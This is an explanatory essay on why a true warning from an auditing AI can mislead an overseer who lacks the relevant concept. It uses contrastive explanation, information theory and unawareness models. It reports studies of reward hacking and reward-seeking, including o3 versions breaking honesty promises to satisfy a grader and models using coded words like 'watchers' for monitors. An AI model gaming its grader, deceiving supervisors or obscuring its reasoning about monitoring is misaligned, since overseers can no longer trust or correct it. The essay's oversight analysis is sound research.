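# When an overseer's missing concepts make an AI's warnings uninformative

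## What happens when a true warning uses a concept its reader lacks?

A warning informs its reader by distinguishing one possible situation from others. If the reader has never thought of the situation it describes, even a true and sincere warning can leave the reader's beliefs unchanged or make them worse. Doctors, engineers and emergency planners have long known versions of this problem. It now matters for artificial intelligence (AI) as well, because developers use AI systems to inspect work that people have no time to check, and base decisions on the systems' reports.

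In a hypothetical case, a company is training an AI model while a second AI audits the training run. The auditing AI warns, "The model's scores are rising for the wrong reason." It means that the model has learned to please its grader, the program that scores its answers, instead of doing the task. The person in charge knows of only one wrong reason for a score to rise, a bug in the scoring script, so they find and fix a small bug and let the training continue. Although the warning was true and the person acted on it the same afternoon, the model keeps learning to please its grader.

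### What an overseer does

An overseer is the person or model that reads an AI's reports and decides whether to approve, correct or stop its work. A report is anything an AI tells its overseer about its work or situation, and a warning is a report that something may cause harm.

Ratings and approvals matter here because they steer training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a grader scores each one, and the training procedure makes the model more likely to produce answers like the high-scoring ones. The grader may be a person who approves or rejects answers, a script that runs tests, or another language model with a list of criteria. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, explained in 2024 that a model trained this way can do what its training literally rewards without doing what the training was meant to teach.

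Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, put this into a formula for the case where the grader is a language model:

score = true quality + bias + noise

Bias is whatever the grader rewards that is unrelated to quality, such as length or flattery. They define reward hacking as training that increases the bias term while true quality stays level or falls. To observe it, they gave a grader a known bias by adding 0.5 to the score of any answer that praised itself. A small model trained on health questions began to exploit the bonus after about 460 steps, and its scores from the grader kept rising. But it then scored 36.1 on a health benchmark, compared with 47.4 for a model trained without the bonus and 42.8 for the same model before this training.

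The score alone doesn't show such a decline, because a score goes up when a model games it, as the practitioners' guide *What Broke & Why* (2026) points out. Developers therefore read the logs too. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a family of language models, describes checking records of the models' behaviour for reward hacking throughout training. Wang and colleagues gave the job to an AI agent, which issues an alert that names the step at which the hacking began and includes the evidence. The agent doesn't propose a remedy, so someone else has to read the alert and decide what to do.

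An overseer can reasonably read "wrong reason" as "scoring bug." *Occamy-1.0* (2026) reports on an AI agent for office work. The agent's developers audited 4,352 runs and confirmed four cases of reward hacking. All four came from repeated attempts at a single task, and the developers mostly blamed defects in the task data and the scoring set-up. They saw little reason to suspect strategic deception at their model's scale.

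The auditing AI in the example had instead found a reward-seeker, which *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes as a model that represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. Wherever the grader rewards what the developer wants, a reward-seeker behaves exactly like a model that pursues the developer's aim. Repairing the script removes one case where the two differ, but it leaves the reward-seeker unchanged and makes it harder to spot.

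### Concepts and contrast sets

The overseer knew every word of the warning but lacked a concept. A concept here means the ability to tell one kind of case from others and to draw conclusions from the difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) describes this as the abilities view, on which having the concept of a cat might amount to being able to tell cats from other things and to make certain inferences about them. Most cognitive scientists instead treat concepts as mental representations, some philosophers take them to be abstract objects, and critics complain that the abilities view explains little about how thinking works. The abilities view is still useful for predicting whether a warning will get through, because anyone can test for an ability. One could show the overseer one run with a miscounting script and another with a reward-seeking model, and ask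 which is which and what to do about each.

Having a concept requires meeting both halves of the definition. A thermometer responds differently to hot and cold but infers nothing. The encyclopedia uses this comparison to present the philosopher Robert Brandom's doubts about animal concepts. An overseer who could pick out the suspicious runs, but did not know that they called for more than a repaired script, would be closer to the thermometer than to someone with the concept.

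Knowing a word is neither necessary nor sufficient for having the concept. The encyclopedia presents the argument that people often form a new concept before they label it. It also describes birds that store food and return sooner for the items that spoil sooner, which many researchers take as evidence of concepts without language. An overseer may also use the term "reward hacking" every day without having the concept, if they take it to mean a bug in a script.

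A reader interprets a report against a contrast set, the alternatives the reader has in mind or could think of. In the overseer's contrast set, the scores were rising either because the model was getting better at the task or because the script was miscounting. Given those two alternatives, the overseer reasoned soundly that the words "wrong reason" ruled out improvement and that the script must be miscounting.

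### No change, a familiar fault, or reassurance

A warning that depends on a concept its reader lacks may not change the reader's beliefs at all. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes such a case, involving a computer-controlled radiation machine. In March 1986, at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, the machine stopped during a treatment and displayed "Malfunction 54". A sheet on its side explained this as a "dose input 2" error, and the centre had no document that explained it further. The operator was used to harmless stops and pressed the key to proceed. The machine had already given the patient an overdose, which later simulations put at 16,500 to 25,000 rads instead of the prescribed 180. He died five months later. The message was poor even for a reader with the right concepts, because it meant that the dose was either too high or too low, and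 the dose display beside it showed far too little radiation. But the operator couldn't tell from the message that the dose might be wrong in either direction.

Perhaps more often, the reader matches the warning to the nearest familiar fault, as the overseer in the training example does. *West Nile Virus Outbreak* (2000), a report by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, describes a similar mistake by health officials in New York in 1999. Patients had encephalitis, an inflammation of the brain, and federal laboratories identified the cause as St. Louis encephalitis, a mosquito-borne virus common in the United States. Birds were also dying in large numbers, but St. Louis encephalitis was not known to kill birds, so federal officials considered the two outbreaks unrelated. Investigators did not establish until late September that both were caused by West Nile virus, a related virus that had never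 before appeared in the western hemisphere. Scientists had identified West Nile virus in 1937, so the concept existed, but the investigators had not been considering it as a possible cause. The mistake did little harm because mosquitoes spread both viruses, so the city's spraying was the right response to either.

A warning can also leave its readers reassured, if they check for every danger they can think of and find nothing. This happened after the first accident at Tyler. Engineers from the manufacturer tested the machine for a day, could not reproduce Malfunction 54, and suggested an electrical problem. One reportedly said that the machine could not overdose a patient. An independent firm looked for an electrical fault and found none. The hospital's physicist checked the calibration and found it satisfactory. On April 7 the centre put the machine back into service, convinced that it was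 working properly. Four days later it displayed Malfunction 54 again, and the second patient died within three weeks.

The staff at Tyler could imagine an overdose, and the physicist says he asked the manufacturer about earlier ones. But nobody there had thought of a fault that appeared only when an experienced operator corrected the prescription very quickly. The physicist discovered it after the second accident, by working through the keystrokes with the operator. None of the earlier checks could have revealed it. The same thing would happen in the training example if the overseer searched the scoring script and found no bug. The overseer would then trust the run more than if the auditing AI had sent no warning.

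An overseer could stop whenever a warning makes no sense. This rule would have helped with "Malfunction 54", but it doesn't help an overseer who has looked for a bug, whether or not they found one, because they believe the warning made sense.

### Lying, error, inattention and missing vocabulary

Four other failures can end with the same bad decision. They need different remedies, so it is worth knowing how to recognise each.

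A lying AI tells its overseer something other than what it has found. An overseer can catch it by changing what the AI stands to gain and checking whether its report changes too. Højmark and colleagues ran such a test on versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run without safety training. They trained copies of each version on invented documents about what its grader rewards, then gave the copies a task they could finish only by breaking a promise of honesty to a supervisor. A version from late in the run broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewards honesty. Its written reasoning often made the choice explicit. An honest AI whose overseer lacked the concept would give the same warning under both sets of documents. Lying calls for changing the AI's training and monitoring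 it more closely, while teaching the overseer more would at most help them notice the lie.

A mistaken AI sincerely reports something false. An overseer can test for this by running the AI on cases where the answer is already known. Wang and colleagues could do this because they had planted the faults themselves. Over six training runs, the best version of their auditing agent missed the interval in which hacking began by a total of 11 steps. A general-purpose coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus model dated one onset to step 121, although the true interval started at step 301. Two simpler monitors, which judged each step in isolation, raised no alarm in three of the six runs. An overseer misled by such reports would need a better auditor.

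An inattentive reader has the concept but does not apply it. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask users by default to approve each command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop looking closely at what they approve. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Inattention gets worse with repetition, whereas a reader who lacks the concept should do as badly on the first warning as on the fiftieth. In figures from Anthropic's tests that the software firm Hyrax relays, people blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more requests. The decline suggests fatigue, but fatigue doesn't explain why people approved most of the dangerous commands even early on. Some may not have understood what the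 commands would do, but the figures don't show whether that was the reason. Fewer and more prominent warnings would help a tired reader but not one who lacks the concept.

Finally, a reader may have the concept but lack the word. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, OpenAI, 2026) found that, as o3's training went on, the model increasingly used words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" for whatever was monitoring or grading it. The researchers understood monitoring and grading, but they still needed extensive manual review to spot what the words referred to. Restating the report in plain language, or pointing to an instance, tests whether only the word is missing. If it is, the reader will then draw the right conclusions at once, and a glossary will solve the problem permanently. After the event, it can be hard to tell whether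 people lacked the word or the concept, as with those on the Philippine coast who heard forecasts of a "storm surge" before Typhoon Haiyan in 2013.

A reader who lacks a concept can learn the word for it from a glossary and still misunderstand the warning. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue for inventing words for the concepts that machines have and people lack, but add that being able to refer to a concept is different from understanding it. Go players can all refer to "move 37", the surprising move that the program AlphaGo made in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, but according to the paper, nobody yet understands the general idea behind it. Four leading grandmasters did learn some of the chess concepts of a related program, AlphaZero, but researchers had to teach them those concepts.

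The remaining case is the overseer of the training run, who received a true report from an honest AI, read it carefully and knew all its words, but lacked a concept it relied on. Such a gap does not always matter. New York sprayed the right insects despite the wrong diagnosis, while the centre at Tyler put a lethal machine back into use. The question is when a missing alternative makes a warning uninformative, and what the sender, who has the concept, can do about it.

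## Why does an explanation depend on the alternatives it is set against?

Philosophers who study explanation have long worked on a problem similar to the overseer's, in which the same true answer can satisfy one person and leave another no better informed. Lipton's *Making a Difference* uses the example of a famine in India. A peasant may explain it by the drought, while someone at the World Health Organization explains it by the government's failure to store food. Both have named a real cause, but they are comparing the famine with different things. The drought explains why India had a famine this year and not in other years, while the lack of stored food explains why India had one when other countries did not.

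Explanations like these are contrastive, meaning they answer questions of the form "why P rather than Q?" The fact, P, is what happened, and the foil, Q, is the alternative someone compares it with.

### Adam and the apple

In *The Scientific Image*, Bas van Fraassen (1980) shows that the right answer to a why-question can depend on an unstated alternative. He takes the question "Why did Adam eat the apple?" and moves the stress from word to word. With the stress on "Adam", the question is why Adam ate it rather than someone else. With the stress on "apple", it is why he didn't choose another fruit, and with the stress on "eat", why he didn't hand the apple back to Eve untouched. "Because he was hungry" explains why he ate the apple rather than handing it back, but not why he chose it over a pear, which would have fed him just as well. Gijsbers (2018), in *Reconciling Contrastive and Non-contrastive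 Explanation*, suggests Satan as the alternative to Adam, in which case hunger explains why it was Adam only if Satan was not hungry.

Van Fraassen therefore defines a why-question by three things, which he writes as a triple:

Q = ⟨P, X, R⟩

P is the topic, the proposition for which someone wants a reason. X is the contrast class, a set of alternatives that includes the topic. R is the relevance relation, which determines what kind of reason counts. A direct answer asserts that P is true, that everything else in X is false, and that some further proposition A is true and is the kind of reason R requires.

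He illustrates the third part with a father who asks his teenage son why the porch light is on. The son replies that the switch is closed and electricity is reaching the bulb. This sounds impudent if the father wants to know whether they are expecting visitors, but if they are rewiring the house and he fears a short circuit, it is the answer he needs. In both cases the father is asking why the light is on rather than off, so the foil is the same and only the kind of reason he wants has changed.

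Changing the contrast class can leave a question with no answer. Paresis is a disease that only people with untreated syphilis develop, and most of them never do. If a mother asks why her eldest son has it and his brothers don't, "he had untreated syphilis" is a good answer. But if everyone at the son's country club has also had untreated syphilis, and she asks why he is the only member with paresis, the same answer explains nothing, because it is true of every member.

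Van Fraassen grades an answer partly by how far it favours the topic over its alternatives. In his numerical example, the topic and nine alternatives start with a probability of 0.099 each, and another 990 alternatives share the remaining 0.01. After the answer, the topic has a probability of 0.090 and each of the 999 alternatives has about 0.001. The topic has become slightly less probable, but it is now far more probable than any alternative. Van Fraassen is less confident about this part of his theory and gives no exact measure of favouring, but the example shows that judging an answer requires comparing the topic with its alternatives.

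He also argues that an omniscient being would have all the information needed to answer any why-question, but that this information would not by itself be an explanation. By the same reasoning, an auditing AI that handed over every log from a training run would supply the material for an explanation but leave the overseer to work out what question to ask.

### A true answer to a different question

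In a story that the philosopher Alan Garfinkel used in 1981, a priest asks the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robs banks. "Because that's where the money is," says Sutton. (The Columbia Electronic Encyclopedia's *Sutton, Willie* notes that the real Sutton denied saying this.) The priest wanted to know why Sutton robs banks instead of leading an honest life, but the answer explains only why he robs banks rather than other places.

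The priest has both contrasts in mind, so he can tell that Sutton has answered the wrong one and ask again. The overseer of the training run couldn't do this, because they had only one wrong reason in mind and the warning seemed to fit it.

Lipton's Difference Condition gives a rule for telling which answers fit which foils. To explain why P rather than Q, one must cite a causal difference between P and not-Q. The difference consists of a cause of P together with "the absence of a corresponding event in the history of not-Q". Lipton works this through on a choice made by the philosopher David Lewis, who went to Monash University in Australia in 1979 rather than to Oxford:

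- Monash had invited him. If Oxford had not, the invitation explains the choice, because it helped to cause the visit and nothing corresponding to it happened at Oxford.
- If Oxford had invited him too, the invitation from Monash was still a cause of his going there, but it no longer explains why he chose Monash over Oxford.
- He wanted to be where he had good friends. That was also a cause, but he had good friends at Oxford as well, so it doesn't explain the choice either.

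The rule compares two histories, and changing the foil changes one of them. A cause missing from the history of Q may be present in the history of R, so a good answer to "why P rather than Q?" may fail for "why P rather than R?" Lipton's example is a sprinter, Johnson, who wins a race after taking steroids. The steroids explain why he won rather than a rival who took none, but not why he won rather than a rival who also took them.

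Lipton acknowledged that he had no general account of what makes an event "corresponding", and that the rule fits awkwardly where there is only one history, as when the mercury in a thermometer rises rather than falls. Sober gives a clearer counterexample in *Contrastive Causal Explanation and the Explanatoriness of Deterministic and Probabilistic Hypotheses Theories*. If a coin is heavily biased towards heads, the bias explains why it landed heads rather than tails, although one cause accounts for both the heads and the absence of tails.

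Sober's replacement for Lipton's rule requires that the explanation correctly describe what caused the fact and what prevented the foil, and that it make the fact more probable than the foil. Suppose an urn holds one green ball for every four red ones, and someone draws a green one without looking. The contents of the urn explain why the ball was green rather than purple, because green had a probability of 0.2 and purple had none. They don't explain why it was green rather than red, because red had a probability of 0.8. So Sober still agrees with Lipton that the same true statement can explain a fact against one foil but not against another.

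Sober leaves the question of which alternatives come to mind out of his account because he considers it a matter of psychology. This is his reply to the objection that nobody looking at an urn of red and green balls would think of purple. Leaving the question out is reasonable for a theory of which causes explain which contrasts, but a warning has to reach a particular reader, so it matters a great deal which alternatives that reader thinks of.

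### Why people leave the foil out

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018) draws on more than 250 publications about how people explain things to each other. Miller's first major finding is that people ask why one event happened instead of another, even when they mention only the first. He also found that people expect to hear only one or two of an event's many causes, and that explainers adapt what they say to what they think the listener believes.

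People usually leave the foil out because they think it is obvious. Van Fraassen observes that a question such as "Why did the sample burn green?" needs no list of other colours. But the explainer then has to guess the foil to choose which one or two causes to mention. If the guess is wrong, the listener hears a true answer to a question they didn't ask, and may not be able to tell from the answer that this has happened.

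Expertise may make an explainer worse at guessing the foil. Miller warns that the people who best understand an AI system's decisions are badly placed to judge whether an explanation will help a lay user. An AI that audits training runs could have the same difficulty, because it constantly uses the alternative its overseer has missed. An obvious remedy is to state the foil outright. Researchers have tested this in AI systems, and a later section describes the results.

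Miller's survey covers a selection of the literature and focuses on everyday explanations, so it is better evidence of how people usually ask for explanations than of what every explanation must contain.

### From explanations to warnings

The argument so far concerns answers to "why?", but the auditing AI made an assertion without being asked a question. Someone who asks "why P rather than Q?" also already knows that P happened and has thought of Q, while someone who receives a warning may have thought of neither.

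The theory of questions in linguistics and logic provides the missing step. C. L. Hamblin wrote in 1973 that a question sets up a choice between the propositions that count as answers to it (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on questions). Groenendijk and Stokhof treated a question as a partition, a division of all the possible situations into groups (*On the Semantics of Questions and the Pragmatics of Answers*, 1984). *Question meaning = resolution conditions* defines the groups so that two situations belong to the same one exactly when the question has the same true and complete answer in both. An assertion helps answer the question if it eliminates at least one group, and answers it completely if only one group is left.

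A reader's concepts impose a partition too, in which each group contains situations that the reader cannot tell apart. In the training example there are two possible faults, a bug in the scoring script and a model that has learned to please its grader. Either can occur without the other, which gives four situations:

| | The model is trying to do the task | The model is trying to please its grader |
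|---|---|---|
| **The script is sound** | No fault | Grader-pleasing only |
| **The script has a bug** | Bug only | Both faults |

The overseer can tell the rows apart but not the columns. The auditing AI has discovered that the true situation is in the right-hand column. That column contains one situation from each row, so the overseer can't use the discovery to rule out either row or to learn whether there is a bug.

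An overseer who realised this would at least know that they had learned nothing about the script. Van Fraassen's discussion of questions, which draws on work by the logician Nuel Belnap, shows how they could instead become confident of something false. Someone asks a woman whether she wore her black hat or her white one yesterday, and she replies, "I did not wear the white one." The questioner assumes that she wore one of the two, and concludes that she wore the black. Van Fraassen calls her reply a relatively complete answer, because it implies one of the expected answers when combined with the questioner's assumption. But if she wore no hat, the questioner has reasoned correctly from a true reply to a false conclusion.

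The overseer reasoned in the same way, from the assumption that only improvement or a miscount could make the scores rise.

In van Fraassen's terms, the questioner needed a correction, a reply that denies the assumption behind the question. The woman could have said "Neither." The auditing AI could have added, "The scores would still be rising if the script were perfect." This addition would have stopped the overseer from blaming the script, but it would not have told them what was happening instead. To offer it, the AI would have needed to know or guess what the overseer was assuming.

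Which evidence is useful also depends on the alternatives being considered. Suppose the auditing AI reports that the model is doing no better on a separate test of the same task. This counts against the model having improved, but it is the result we would expect whether the script is miscounting or the model has learned what its grader likes. Recounting the scores by hand would distinguish between those two explanations.

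The table also shows why finding a real bug didn't rule out that the model was trying to please its grader. Lipton points out that a fact and its foil can often both be true, even though "rather than" suggests that they exclude each other. It makes sense to ask why Jane rather than Frank won the philosophy prize even if the committee sometimes awards two. When the overseer found a bug, they learned that the true situation was in the bottom row, which includes the case with both faults. Repairing the script moved the situation to the top row, but the model was still trying to please its grader.

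The partition view puts every possible situation in some group, so it can describe an overseer who doesn't distinguish between two faults, but not one who has never thought of the second fault and whose list of possibilities omits it.

### Are all explanations contrastive?

Van Fraassen and Garfinkel thought that every explanation is set against an alternative, or foil, even when nobody mentions it. Khalifa, who calls himself a "card-carrying" contrastivist, supports them with the case of Jane, who did well in chemistry. Explaining why she did better than John takes a different kind of answer from explaining why she did better in chemistry than in biology. Other philosophers think contrastive explanations are ordinary explanations with something added, or that some explanations have no foil.

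The simplest version of the first objection comes from Dennis Temple and John Carroll, who hold that to explain "P rather than Q" is to explain "P and not Q", one part at a time. Sober replies that if P excludes both Q and R, then "P and not Q" and "P and not R" are each true in exactly the same situations as P. On Temple's view, one explanation of P should therefore serve for both contrasts. But the two contrasts can need different explanations. Sutton may have robbed the bank rather than the candy store because the bank had more money, and the bank rather than the bar because bar owners keep weapons and are willing to use them.

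Lipton offers another argument against the objection, which is that a contrast can be easier to explain than the plain fact. One evening he went to see the play *Jumpers* when *Candide* was also on. His taste for contemporary plays explains why he chose *Jumpers* over *Candide*, but it may not explain why he went to *Jumpers*, because it doesn't explain why he went out. Carroll answers that the preference does explain why Lipton went to *Jumpers*. Gijsbers finds this hard to accept, and imagines a man who keeps sticking a knife into his hand and says that holding his hand in a fire would hurt more. This may explain why the man prefers the knife to the fire, but not why he is stabbing himself.

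The theatre example doesn't refute Christopher Hitchcock's version of the objection. He proposes that explaining why P rather than Q means explaining P on the assumption that one of the two is true. If we assume that Lipton went to one of the two plays, his taste is enough to explain why he went to that one. Sober objects to Hitchcock's test, which is whether a piece of information changes the probability of P under that assumption. If exactly one of P and Q is true, anything that changes the probability of P changes the probability of Q by the same amount in the opposite direction. Information can therefore pass the test even if it favours Q.

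The second objection is that people sometimes just want to know why something happened. Gijsbers imagines someone who asks why there is a green flame here, but who doesn't care why it isn't red or why there is a flame rather than none. A contrastivist can insist that the foil is "there being no green flame here", but this foil rules nothing out, so it adds nothing to the question. Gijsbers accepts that such questions are possible, but a literal answer would have to include everything that made a difference to the flame, and nobody can supply that.

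He concludes that both sides are right. A full explanation would have no foil and would list every difference-maker, while a contrastive explanation is a part of it. The only remaining dispute is which of them should be called an "explanation". This persuasively settles the cases he considers, but he deliberately leaves out foils that are compatible with the fact, such as Lipton's, where one man falls ill and another stays well. The two faults in the training run are also compatible with each other.

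If the objectors are right, it is wrong to claim that "the scores are rising for the wrong reason" has no definite meaning until someone supplies a foil. The auditing AI could have explained the rise, and the overseer, like the priest, would have needed a different part of the explanation. Naming the foil would help the AI communicate, but it would not affect whether the AI had explained anything.

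The argument about the overseer's mistake doesn't depend on this claim. The questioner reasoned validly from a false assumption about the hat, and would have made the same error whichever theory of explanation is true. The table of faults doesn't need a theory of explanation either, because it concerns what an assertion rules out. And if Gijsbers is right that nobody can give a full explanation, the sender of a warning must always choose which part to give, and can choose one the reader is unable to use.

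Both arguments concern what a reader learns from a warning, not what the reader does about it. An overseer who trusts the AI enough can stop a run when told to "stop the run", without any idea what is wrong.

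## How much can a warning tell a reader who is missing an alternative?

Adding probabilities to a reader's partition lets us calculate how much of a warning's information reaches the reader. Suppose that 90% of training runs have no fault, 8% have a bug in the scoring script, and in 2% the model has learned to please its grader. These figures are hypothetical and, for simplicity, leave out runs with both faults. The auditing AI inspects every run, never makes a mistake, and reports "no fault", "scoring bug" or "grader-pleasing", which is more precise than reporting "the wrong reason". An overseer who lacks the concept of grader-pleasing takes both "scoring bug" and "grader-pleasing" to mean only that the run has a fault.

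In the calculation, X is the situation, Y is the AI's report, and Z is the group into which the reader sorts the report.

### Measuring what gets through

Information theory measures the information in an event by how improbable the event was. Learning that an event with probability p has happened provides log₂(1/p) bits, so the result of a fair coin toss provides one bit. In the example, "no fault" provides 0.15 bits because the overseer expected it, while "scoring bug" provides 3.64 bits and "grader-pleasing" provides 5.64.

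The entropy of the situation, H(X), is the average of these amounts, weighted by how often each situation occurs:

H(X) = 0.90 × 0.152 + 0.08 × 3.644 + 0.02 × 5.644 = 0.541 bits

Entropy measures how uncertain someone is before any report arrives. Mutual information measures how much a report reduces that uncertainty on average:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Here H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty that remains after the report. A reader who understands all three reports has no uncertainty left, so they receive the full 0.541 bits.

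In 10% of runs, the overseer who merges the two faults learns only that there is a fault, which is a bug four times out of five. The uncertainty left in those runs is the entropy of a choice between two possibilities with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, which is 0.722 bits. Averaged over all runs, this is 0.072 bits, so the overseer receives 0.541 − 0.072 = 0.469 bits and loses about 13% of the information.

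### Why interpretation cannot add information

The overseer can't recover the missing 0.072 bits by thinking harder about what they heard. This follows from a theorem called the data-processing inequality. It applies whenever Z depends on the situation only through the report:

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y)

To prove it, work out what the report and the reader's version of it reveal together. Someone who already has the report learns nothing more from the reader's version, so together they reveal I(X;Y). Now take them in the opposite order. The reader's version reveals I(X;Z), and the report then adds whatever the reader's version left out, which we write as I(X;Y|Z). Both totals must be the same:

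I(X;Y) = I(X;Z) + I(X;Y|Z)

The last term can't be negative, so I(X;Z) can't exceed I(X;Y). In the example, this term is the missing 0.072 bits. It would be zero only if the merged reports had the same implications for the situation.

The theorem also covers anyone who relies on the overseer's version. If the overseer writes "fault found" in a log, a colleague who understands grader-pleasing can't tell from the entry which fault it was. To find out, the colleague would have to read the original report or inspect the run. The inequality doesn't limit what they could learn by inspecting the run, because that information didn't pass through the overseer.

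### When a warning changes nothing

Bayes' rule shows when a warning leaves its reader's beliefs exactly as they were. For any two alternatives A and B that the reader has in mind,

odds of A against B after the warning = odds before × P(warning | A) / P(warning | B)

If the reader thinks the warning is equally likely under every alternative they consider, the fraction is always 1 and none of the odds change. The warning then gives that reader no information, however much it would give someone else.

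For example, an overseer who considers only whether the script is sound might put the odds at nine to one that it is. If reports of grader-pleasing are equally common with sound and faulty scripts, such a report should not change those odds.

The overseer in the training example expected a warning when the script had a bug and hardly ever otherwise, so the fraction was very large for them. An uninformative warning would have been better, because they would at least have kept their original doubts.

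### A small loss of information can be expensive

Suppose that repairing the script costs 1 and that halting the run and retraining the model costs 5. Halting cures either fault, while a repair cures only a bug. Grader-pleasing that nobody treats costs 100. The expected cost per run depends on how the overseer responds to a report of a fault:

| Overseer's response | Cost if there is a bug (8% of runs) | Cost if the model is pleasing its grader (2% of runs) | Expected cost per run |
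|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs bugs and halts for grader-pleasing | 1 | 5 | 0.18 |
| Always halts | 5 | 5 | 0.50 |
| Always repairs the script | 1 | 101 | 2.10 |

An overseer who always repairs the script has more than eleven times the expected loss of one who understands the reports, although they miss only 0.072 bits of information. Without any audit, the expected loss from grader-pleasing would be 0.02 × 100 = 2.00 per run. Always repairing the script doesn't reduce that loss, so the AI's correct reports of grader-pleasing haven't helped this overseer.

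The loss in bits depends only on the probabilities, so it doesn't measure how much a missing distinction matters. If the penalty for untreated grader-pleasing were 4 instead of 100, an overseer who always repaired the script would incur a penalty of 0.18 per run, the same as one with full understanding, but would still be missing 0.072 bits.

### Uncertain or unaware

The figure of 0.469 bits applies to two different overseers. One knows that "fault" covers a second, more serious problem as well as bugs, but can't tell from a report which has occurred. After a warning, this overseer thinks there is a 20% chance that a repair would leave the serious problem untreated. Repairing would cost 1 + 0.20 × 100 = 21 on average, so they halt the run instead, at a cost of 5. The other overseer has never thought of any fault except a bug. They are sure that a repair will work, so they expect it to cost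 only 1 and choose it.

Both overseers sort the reports into the same groups, but one loses 0.50 per run and the other loses 2.10. Full understanding would reduce the second overseer's loss by 1.92 per run, and just realising that the category is mixed would reduce it by 1.60. The overseer would not need to tell the faults apart to get this smaller reduction. They also would not need an accurate estimate of the mixture, because halting leads to a smaller loss whenever grader-pleasing makes up more than 4% of the faults.

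The second overseer is unaware of grader-pleasing. *Preference-Based Unawareness* (Schipper, 2013) describes unawareness as "the lack of conception rather than the lack of information". *A partial-state space model of unawareness* (Holliday, 2024) makes the same distinction. Someone uncertain about an event can conceive of it but doesn't know whether it has happened, whereas someone unaware of it doesn't have it in mind at all. Holliday's example is an investor who wrongly believes that a firm is profitable, and who may be overconfident because he has never thought of a sophisticated type of fraud. If he became aware of it, he would realise that none of his checks had ruled it out. The overseer who searches the scoring script may be overconfident for the same reason, since that search doesn't rule out grader-pleasing.

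Holliday formally defines awareness as an ability. Roughly, a person is aware of an event if they can divide any possibility they have in mind into the case where the event happens and the case where it doesn't. On this definition, someone can be aware of a narrow event without being aware of a broader one that includes it. For example, an overseer might understand that a model pads its answers because the grader rewards length, yet have no general concept of pleasing a grader.

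Assigning an event a probability of zero is different from being unaware of it, and Schipper shows how the difference would appear in people's choices. A bet might make one payment if a model is pleasing its grader and another if it isn't. Someone certain that it isn't cares a great deal about the second payment but not about the first, while someone unaware of grader-pleasing ignores both. Schipper has in mind choices such as buying a firm, where the payments are in the small print and the buyer may never notice them. The test would be hard to run by asking people directly, because describing the bet would make them aware of the event.

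### Why a partition cannot describe unawareness

In a partition model, a person who doesn't know something always knows that they don't know it. The overseer who halts fits this description, because they know they can't tell which fault has occurred. The unaware overseer, however, doesn't know whether the model is pleasing its grader, and doesn't know that they don't know.

In 1998, the economists Eddie Dekel, Barton Lipman and Aldo Rustichini published a theorem that many took to show that no standard state-space model could represent unawareness. Rathke (2024), in *Revisiting the state-space model of unawareness*, calls it a classical result but proposes a way around it. *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness* (2016) accepts the theorem but argues that it isn't general enough to support the usual conclusion. Holliday avoids that conclusion by weakening one of the theorem's assumptions.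 These works disagree about which mathematics can represent an unaware person, but they all accept that such people exist.

Schipper and two colleagues developed the approach that Holliday says economists use most often. It replaces the single list of situations with several lists, some with richer vocabularies than others. A rule translates each situation into a poorer vocabulary by deleting whatever that vocabulary can't express.

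In the training example, the richer list describes both the script and the model's aim, while the unaware overseer's list describes only the script. A true report of "sound script, model trying to please its grader" therefore becomes "sound script" in the overseer's vocabulary, which they take to mean that the run has no fault.

### Placeholders for what a reader cannot name

People can know that they are unaware of something without being able to say what it is. Halpern and Rêgo (2009), in *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness Revisited*, give the example of primary-care doctors who know that specialists are aware of things that could improve a patient's treatment, but don't know what those things are. An earlier version of their logic could represent this, but not a person who is unsure whether they are missing anything. The 2009 version can represent that uncertainty because it allows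 each situation the person considers possible to have its own vocabulary.

*Extensive Games with Possibly Unaware Players* (Halpern and Rêgo, 2007), an earlier paper by the same researchers, studies how unawareness affects decisions. In its opening example, a player can end the game and receive 1, or pass the turn to an opponent. The player knows of only one reply the opponent could make, which would leave the player with 0, so the player ends the game. But the opponent has another possible reply, and a player who expected it would have passed.

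To represent a player who suspects something like this, Halpern and Rêgo add a "virtual move" to the player's picture of the game. The player can't say what the move is, but can estimate how good or bad its results would be. Halpern and Rêgo compare this to a chess program, which looks a certain number of moves ahead and then estimates the value of the resulting position. A virtual move can change what a player does. A country that suspects its enemy has a weapon it can't imagine may be more willing to make peace, and someone who expects to discover more options may put off a decision.

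An overseer could likewise add a placeholder for "some fault that a repair won't fix". In the example, halting costs 4 more than repairing, so the overseer should halt if the probability of the unknown fault, multiplied by its cost if untreated, is more than 4. They can do this without naming the fault, but they need rough figures for its probability and cost, which they might get from how often past repairs failed and what happened afterwards.

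*Dynamic Awareness* (Halpern and Piermont, 2020) extends this idea to people who later discover what they were missing. Its placeholders, called "shadow propositions", stand for a person's vague conception of facts that they can't yet express. When the person becomes aware of a new proposition, it replaces one of the shadows, but the person may not know which one. An overseer might have one placeholder for faults that need retraining and another for faults that need a different kind of repair. If the AI then reports "grader-pleasing", the overseer has a name for the fault but may still not know which response it needs.

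### What an unaware reader learns from silence

Readers can often learn from what a sender leaves out. Halpern and Piermont give the example of restaurants that receive hygiene ratings from A to F and can choose whether to display them. A restaurant with an A will display it, so customers can infer that a restaurant displaying no rating has a B or worse. Restaurants with a B will then display theirs, to avoid being mistaken for something worse. The same reasoning applies to each lower rating, until only restaurants with an F have no reason to display theirs, a process economists call unravelling.

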